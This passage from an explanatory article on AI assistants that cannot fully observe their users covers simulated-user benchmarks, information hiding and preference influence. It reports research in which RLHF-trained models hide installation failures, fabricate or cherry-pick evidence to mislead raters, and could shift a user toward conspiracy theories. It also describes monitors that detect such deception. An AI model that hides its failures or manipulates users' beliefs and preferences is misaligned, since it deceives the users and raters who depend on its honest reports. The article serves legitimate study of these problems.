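Spoken conversation also makes timing harder. A second part of τ³-bench simulates calls with background noise, poor connections and callers who interrupt. The assistant has to decide when to stop talking and which sounds to ignore. When the benchmark launched, voice assistants completed 31–51% of tasks in clean conditions and 26–38% in realistic ones, while text models with reasoning reached about 85%. In one typical failure, noise drowns out the caller's "yes", and the assistant keeps asking for confirmation.

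### How simulated users differ from people

These tests are informative only to the extent that the simulated user behaves like a person. Barres and colleagues checked conversations by hand and found that the simulated user made mistakes in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of shopping conversations and 16% of phone support conversations, where the user's tools limit what it can do. Mistakes that made the task impossible occurred in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations, respectively.

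A simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still be unlike a real customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customer in 165 shopping and airline tasks from the original τ-bench. GPT-5.2 was the assistant for both groups. The table shows how some of the messages differed.

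| Share of messages that | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulated users, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. It succeeded less often with models designed to imitate users than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty in following the instructions, not to greater realism. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study, some features of its messages improved, but it resembled people less overall.

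The people were also following a script, so real customers with their own problems may differ even more. Word counts are a rough way to detect politeness or uncertainty, but the difference in success rates doesn't depend on them. That difference is large enough to matter to a company deciding whether an assistant is ready for customers.

The difference also varies by task and by person. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) grouped shopping tasks by how often GPT-4o had solved them with a simulated user. GPT-4o succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks it had never solved in five simulated attempts, and with only 39.0% on tasks it had solved three times out of five. Some of this mismatch is to be expected when tasks are grouped by so few attempts, since GPT-4o may have failed a task five times by chance. Still, a simulated test that ranks tasks this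 poorly is a weak guide to where an assistant needs to ask more.

Among the American participants, the assistant succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated users also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences between participants from India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were not statistically significant. A designer who sets the assistant's thresholds using only simulated users could therefore set them less accurately for some groups than for others.

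τ-bench counts a task as successful if the database ends up in the expected state, but people often disagree with the result. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Mistakes in the tasks themselves may explain some of these disagreements. But an assistant that learns only from the final state of the database won't learn that a user found its questions tiresome.

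Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people. For the office assistant, the test with people should include users who give short answers, ignore questions or change their minds, because these users most affect how useful it is to ask.

### Signs of a bad choice rule

An assistant can have an accurate belief and still choose badly. The designer can often tell from its records.

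| Sign | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| needless questions | the assumed cost of a question is too low, or the rule rewards any reduction in uncertainty | count how often the answer changes what the assistant does |
| confident wrong actions | the rule treats the most likely goal as certain, or the user model is wrong | compare the belief before each action with how often the action was right |
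| endless waiting | the rule assumes that the goal will soon become clear by itself | test the assistant with a user who does nothing |
| help that the user undoes | the goal was wrong, or the user wanted to do the task themselves | look at what the user does next |

Suppose the office assistant has asked 200 questions, each of which lowered the user's reward by 1, and 196 of the answers confirmed the goal it already thought most likely. Its guess was right 98% of the time, which is above the earlier threshold of 0.967, so it should usually have acted without asking. If only 160 answers had confirmed its guess, most of the questions would have been worthwhile, even though four out of five answers didn't change the guess.

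To test for endless waiting, the designer can leave the program open with the belief at 0.80 and see whether the assistant ever asks. A rule such as QMDP, which assumes the state will be fully known from the next step on, may never ask. A time limit would prevent the longest waits but wouldn't correct the scores that cause them.

When users undo the assistant's help, their next action indicates what the designer should change. Suppose the assistant opens last year's report unasked and the user closes it. If the user then starts a new document, they probably had a different goal, so the designer should check the user model. If the user instead reopens the report from the archive, they wanted the report but not that kind of help. The assistant's belief was right, so the designer should lower the value assigned to opening documents unasked and have the assistant offer a link instead.

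## What happens when the assistant shapes what the user sees

An assistant that offers links also decides which files the user notices. Suppose "Reports" holds ten files and the assistant knows that eight of them are outdated. If it lists only the two current ones, the user finds the right file faster but may conclude that the other eight no longer exist.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study such choices in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. In their assistance game, unlike the games described earlier, the user and the assistant each see only part of the environment. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant sometimes has to hide information from the user, even though both want the same outcome.

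Under one definition, an assistant's action interferes with the user's observations if another action would have the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but give the user a more informative signal. One signal is at least as informative as another if someone who has the first could produce the second from it without knowing the state. A list of ten files is more informative than a list of two of them, because anyone with the longer list can cross out the other eight, but nobody can recover the ten from the two. Leaving out a message to save the user's time is not interference, because sending it would change the immediate reward.

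Interference doesn't have to mislead a user who knows the assistant's policy. That user can still form correct probabilities about the world, though with more uncertainty, which is why Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception". But few users know an assistant's policy that well.

The best assistant often reveals more than it has to. In one example, an assistant installs software on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment that earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment loses 0.5 on average, so the user does nothing and earns 0. If the assistant turns on logging first, the user runs the experiment only when the installation worked, and earns 0.5 on average.

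### Hiding to pass on information

Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. There are ten versions, and only some are available. The user sees which are available, but only the assistant sees which are compatible with the user's other software. The assistant can't send a message and can only remove versions from the list. The user and the assistant each earn 1 if the user installs a version that is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

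If two of six available versions are compatible, a user who sees the full list picks a working version a third of the time, but always succeeds if the assistant removes the incompatible ones. Removing nothing is the only one of the assistant's 1,024 possible actions that doesn't interfere, so every optimal pair of policies involves interference.

This seems to contradict the rule that free information never hurts a single agent. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at the assistant's whole policy. A user who doesn't know why a version is missing only loses information when the assistant removes it. But a user who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions can tell from the short list which versions will work, and couldn't tell that from the full list.

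The paper proves that every game of this kind has at least one optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere. If the assistant withholds something in an optimal pair, we can replace its policy with a more informative one that has the same other effects. The user can discard the extra information and act exactly as before, so the pair earns the same reward without the withholding.

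According to two other theorems, an optimal assistant can do without individual hiding actions if it knows nothing the user doesn't, or if it can send the user unlimited messages without penalty. In the second case, it shows the full list and says which versions will work, but a user who doesn't read this message again succeeds a third of the time. Emmons and colleagues caution that real messages take time and that users may misunderstand them.

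### Hiding to learn what the user wants

An assistant may also change what the user sees so that the user's choice reveals more about their preferences. In another example, a user chooses one of two machines for a computing job. The user cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether its CPU comes from AMD or Intel. The assistant knows neither preference. Later it has to choose between a GPU and a CPU machine for the user, and choosing the right type is worth 10.

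Suppose both machines on offer today are CPU machines, and the user is equally likely to prefer either type. If the assistant shows them truthfully, the user picks their favourite brand, worth 1, but the assistant learns nothing about the preferred type, which matters more. Its later guess is worth 5 on average, for a total of 6. If the assistant makes one machine look like a GPU machine, it learns the preferred type from the user's choice. The user then gets their favourite brand only half the time, but the later choice is always right, for an average total of 10.5.

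In this case, the assistant's policy as a whole interferes. The theorem about whole policies still holds, because it guarantees only that some optimal pair of policies avoids interference. In that pair, the user picks the first machine to signal "GPU" and the second to signal "CPU", regardless of brand. People who haven't agreed on such a code would pick the machine they like. Emmons and colleagues prove that even with these users, the assistant doesn't need to disguise the choices if both sides can freely send each other messages.

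They have in mind assistants that make many decisions, where constant questions would be a burden. In this example, however, one question is enough. The user would get the favourite brand now and the right type later, worth 11 minus the penalty for asking, so asking is better than the disguise whenever that penalty is less than 0.5.

### Hiding to make a choice easier

The third reason is that users make mistakes. For example, a user has to choose between two options for a command. The worse option is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary identifies the better option, and the full manual also gives the difference in value.

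A perfect user would earn 4 on average with either text. Now suppose the user is Boltzmann-rational, so that mistakes become more common as the difference in value gets smaller. With β = 1, the summary is worth

4 · e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1) = 3.93

and the manual is worth

½ · 7 · e⁷ / (e⁷ + 1) + ½ · e / (e + 1) = 3.86

The manual does worse because half of the time the user reads in it that little is at stake, and then picks the worse option 27% of the time. With the summary, the user expects a difference of 4 and picks the worse option only 2% of the time.

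The result depends on how reliable the user is.

| β | Summary | Full manual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.94 |

A careless user gains more from learning that a choice is important. Emmons and colleagues prove in general that the fuller information is at least as good as less information for sufficiently unreliable users. They also prove that it harms sufficiently reliable users if it shows only how much better the best option is.

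Letting the user and assistant exchange messages freely doesn't remove this incentive, because neither has private information to share. In this example, the incentive disappears if the user always picks the better option or makes mistakes often enough, as at β = 0.5. There is also little evidence for it. Emmons and colleagues describe the manual as long and easy to misread, but the formula includes neither its length nor its reading time. The effect comes entirely from the Boltzmann model, and nobody in the study read either text.

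### How much to hide

When the user also has private information, hiding options has a drawback. Emmons and colleagues simulated a game with five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The user sees the first number of each product, and the assistant sees some of the second numbers. Before the user chooses a product, the assistant hides those with the lowest second numbers it sees.

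For a user who always picks the highest number in view, the average rewards can be calculated exactly.

| Products hidden | Assistant sees none of its numbers | Assistant sees all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

An assistant with no information of its own should hide nothing. One that sees everything on its side should hide two or three products, but hiding four makes no use of what the user knows. If the assistant and user could exchange their numbers, they would average 1.48, more than any amount of hiding achieves.

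The simulations used 30,000 runs per setting and also varied the user's reliability, with an assistant that sees two of its numbers. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which amounts to making the choice itself. For a completely random user, hiding four products raises the average from 1.00 to 1.21. An assistant that underestimates its user's reliability would therefore take decisions away from someone who could have made them well.

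### Training on what raters can see

These assistants hide information for the user's benefit, but training can also teach an assistant to hide its failures. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of results, and the assistant is rewarded for producing the kind of result they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that when these people see only part of what the assistant did, standard RLHF maximises how good the work looks to them, given what they believe about the part they didn't see.

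Lang and colleagues identify two ways this can go wrong, both measured against the truly best policy. In deceptive inflation, the assistant gets better ratings and raters overestimate its work more. In overjustification, raters underestimate its work less, but the work is worse because the assistant puts too much effort into making a good impression. The researchers prove that if events fully determine what raters observe, and training favors a worse policy over the best one, the worse policy shows at least one of these problems.

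Deceptive inflation can occur when an assistant tries to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, and the rater sees only the log. Suppose skipping CUDA is worth 0, a visible failure −5, and a failure with hidden error messages −6. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure. A rater who considers both equally likely values such a log at −3, which is better than the −5 for a visible failure. Training therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors, unless the rater believes the probability of a hidden failure is above 5/6.

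In the overjustification example, the assistant installs Python and then NumPy, a library for calculations. Success is worth 5 and failure −1, and the installation is assumed to succeed half the time. A quiet installation appears in the log only if it fails. The assistant can instead produce a long log that proves success, but having to read it subtracts 1 from the value to the rater. The last two columns show how each behaviour looks to raters who believe, with probability 0.1 or 0.5, that a silent log means success.

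| Behaviour | True value | Looks like, at 0.1 | Looks like, at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| quiet installation | 2.0 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| installation with a long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| no installation | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The assistant learns to write long logs (overjustification) when the rater is sceptical, and to skip the installation (deceptive inflation) when the rater is trusting. Installing quietly is the best choice, but it never gets the best rating because doing nothing always looks better to the rater.

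In the earlier example, the assistant turned on logging because the shared reward depended on the user's next decision. Under RLHF, the assistant's reward depends only on the raters' opinion of its work. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between these two rewards would close if raters knew exactly which policy had produced the log and reasoned perfectly, but they call this case unrealistic.

### What experiments found

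Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human raters. They trained small language models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. After RLHF, the share of results that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the share that were correct barely changed. With a reward based on public ratings of chatbots, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 47% to 70%.

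The trained models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read and often passed the raters' own tests despite being wrong. The programming result is less surprising, because the training reward depended on only the two simplest tests. The question-answering result is stronger evidence, because its reward came from ordinary ratings. Both experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems.

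One remedy is to account for what raters can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases. It produced the best behaviour in three, while standard RLHF produced it in none. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback was compatible with several different goals. The method also requires knowing what raters believe when they see a silent log.

Another remedy is to have a second model read the full record of what the assistant did. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains such a monitor by rewarding it for exposing deception. A separate verifier checks each accusation, and the assistant loses reward for each one the verifier confirms. In the CUDA example, hiding a failure improves its apparent value from −5 to −3. If the monitor catches every hidden failure, any penalty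 above 2 outweighs that gain.

Li and colleagues prove that, with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, every equilibrium of this game has an honest assistant and an accurate monitor. The result still holds if the verifier makes small errors. In tests with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks 26.0% more than the best alternative method. In a simulated web shop, it completed up to 39.8% more tasks without deception. It also worked when the monitor was weaker than the assistant, but it can catch only deception that leaves evidence in the record.

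### Whether language models can plan other people's beliefs

To shape a user's beliefs on purpose, an assistant has to predict what the user will conclude from what they see. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested six language models on this. Each model got a goal such as "Liam believes Ava is in the break room" and had to achieve it by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms, without telling the characters anything. The 600 tasks included true and false beliefs, and beliefs about other characters' beliefs.

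GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to do better than the human participants. Both models and people were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. The researchers also turned each task into a story with questions about who believed what. The table compares the two versions for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs.

| Model | Answered the questions | Created the beliefs |
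|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

Of these four models, Gemini answered the most questions correctly but created the fewest beliefs. Tests that only ask about beliefs, like most of those described earlier, are therefore weak evidence of whether a model can plan to change them. Newer models have replaced all four, so current assistants would probably score higher. The tasks measure ability, not inclination, because the models were told to create the beliefs. Unlike real users, the characters also went wherever the model sent them.

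Sometimes an assistant should withhold information to protect a third person. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of three to five AI agents in 160 workplace scenarios. In one, a human resources agent must help plan layoffs without revealing that a particular employee is on protected leave. Agents could message the whole group or write privately. An overall score from 0 to 1 combined how well they shared the right facts, asked the right colleague, worked quickly and kept secrets.

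GPT-5 achieved the best result, 0.62. The agents were worst at asking. In about 80% of cases where an agent failed to request a fact it needed, it had never asked anyone. For GPT-4o, keeping a written record of what each colleague knew and wanted reduced serious privacy violations from 9.2% to 2.7% and raised the overall score from 0.15 to 0.40. A record of the same size about the agent's own plans raised the score only to 0.33, so modelling the others helped more than note-taking alone. GPT-5's violations hardly changed, falling from 8.1% to 7.6%.

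Agents that shared more of the right facts also tended to leak fewer secrets. An office assistant likewise needs to distinguish what to share from what to withhold. If a colleague's salary review is in "Reports", the assistant should leave that file out of the list it shows the user, but still say where last year's report is.

### When informing becomes manipulation

Every summary leaves something out, so hiding information can't by itself make an assistant manipulative. A more useful test is whether the benefit would remain if the user knew the assistant's rule. The filtered list of CUDA versions works even better once the user knows why versions are missing. The short summary is just as useful to someone who knows that it leaves out the numbers. The disguised machine would still reveal the user's preference, because a user who wants a GPU machine has a reason to choose it even if they know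 it may be fake. Hiding the installation error fails this test, because it improves the rating only if the rater doesn't know that the assistant hides errors.

An assistant that acts in the user's interest therefore loses little by explaining itself. Without an explanation, the disguised machine leaves the user with a false belief, even when there is a good reason for the disguise. Emmons and colleagues suggest telling users when an assistant interferes with what they see and letting them override it. In the office, this could be the line "8 outdated files hidden" under the two files, with a button to show the hidden ones. Users who never read the line could still be misled, so the designer should check whether they notice it.

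### If the assistant can change what the user wants

Disclosure is not enough if the assistant can change the user's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP so that the person's reward function can change over time, partly because of what the AI system does. In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob values seeing them at −100 at first, but once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he values it at +100 each time.

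A system that adds up Bob's rewards as he feels them at each moment gets −100 at the first step and 100 at every later one. The total is positive from the third step on, so the system's best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks have a similar incentive. The definition of assistance used so far also adds up the user's rewards without specifying which version of the user should judge them.

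Using only Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories, but if he already believes them, the system will keep him a conspiracy theorist. A therapy chatbot built this way would encourage the unhealthy thoughts that a client endorsed on the first day. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either allows influence people may not want or is so cautious that the system may do nothing in many situations. The mathematics can't settle the matter, since the same numbers could describe a person who learns to enjoy something worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues hope instead for acceptable compromises, like those people reach when they help each other.

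Planning less far ahead can reduce the incentive. If the system counts only the next step, showing Bob the theories is worth −100, so it doesn't show them. But Carroll and colleagues warn that short horizons can create other incentives to influence people. Short horizons would also discourage useful questions.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, so designers should decide which forms of influence are acceptable and constrain the systems accordingly. For example, people should endorse the changes to their preferences on reflection and not be manipulated into them. Personalised assistants are usually designed as if they had no such influence. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out, they treat the preferences they currently infer as a fixed target.

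Governing influence on preferences requires measuring those preferences, and Kanwal and Tran's own review shows how difficult that is. People's answers depend on how a question is worded. For example, more people favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. Asking users what they want can therefore also change their preferences.

The software company could instead switch off the assistant's suggestions for a random group of users and compare them with the other users after a few months. If people with suggestions start far more new documents, the assistant has changed their behaviour. To find out whether they welcome the change, the company would still have to ask them, preferably before and after they use the assistant.
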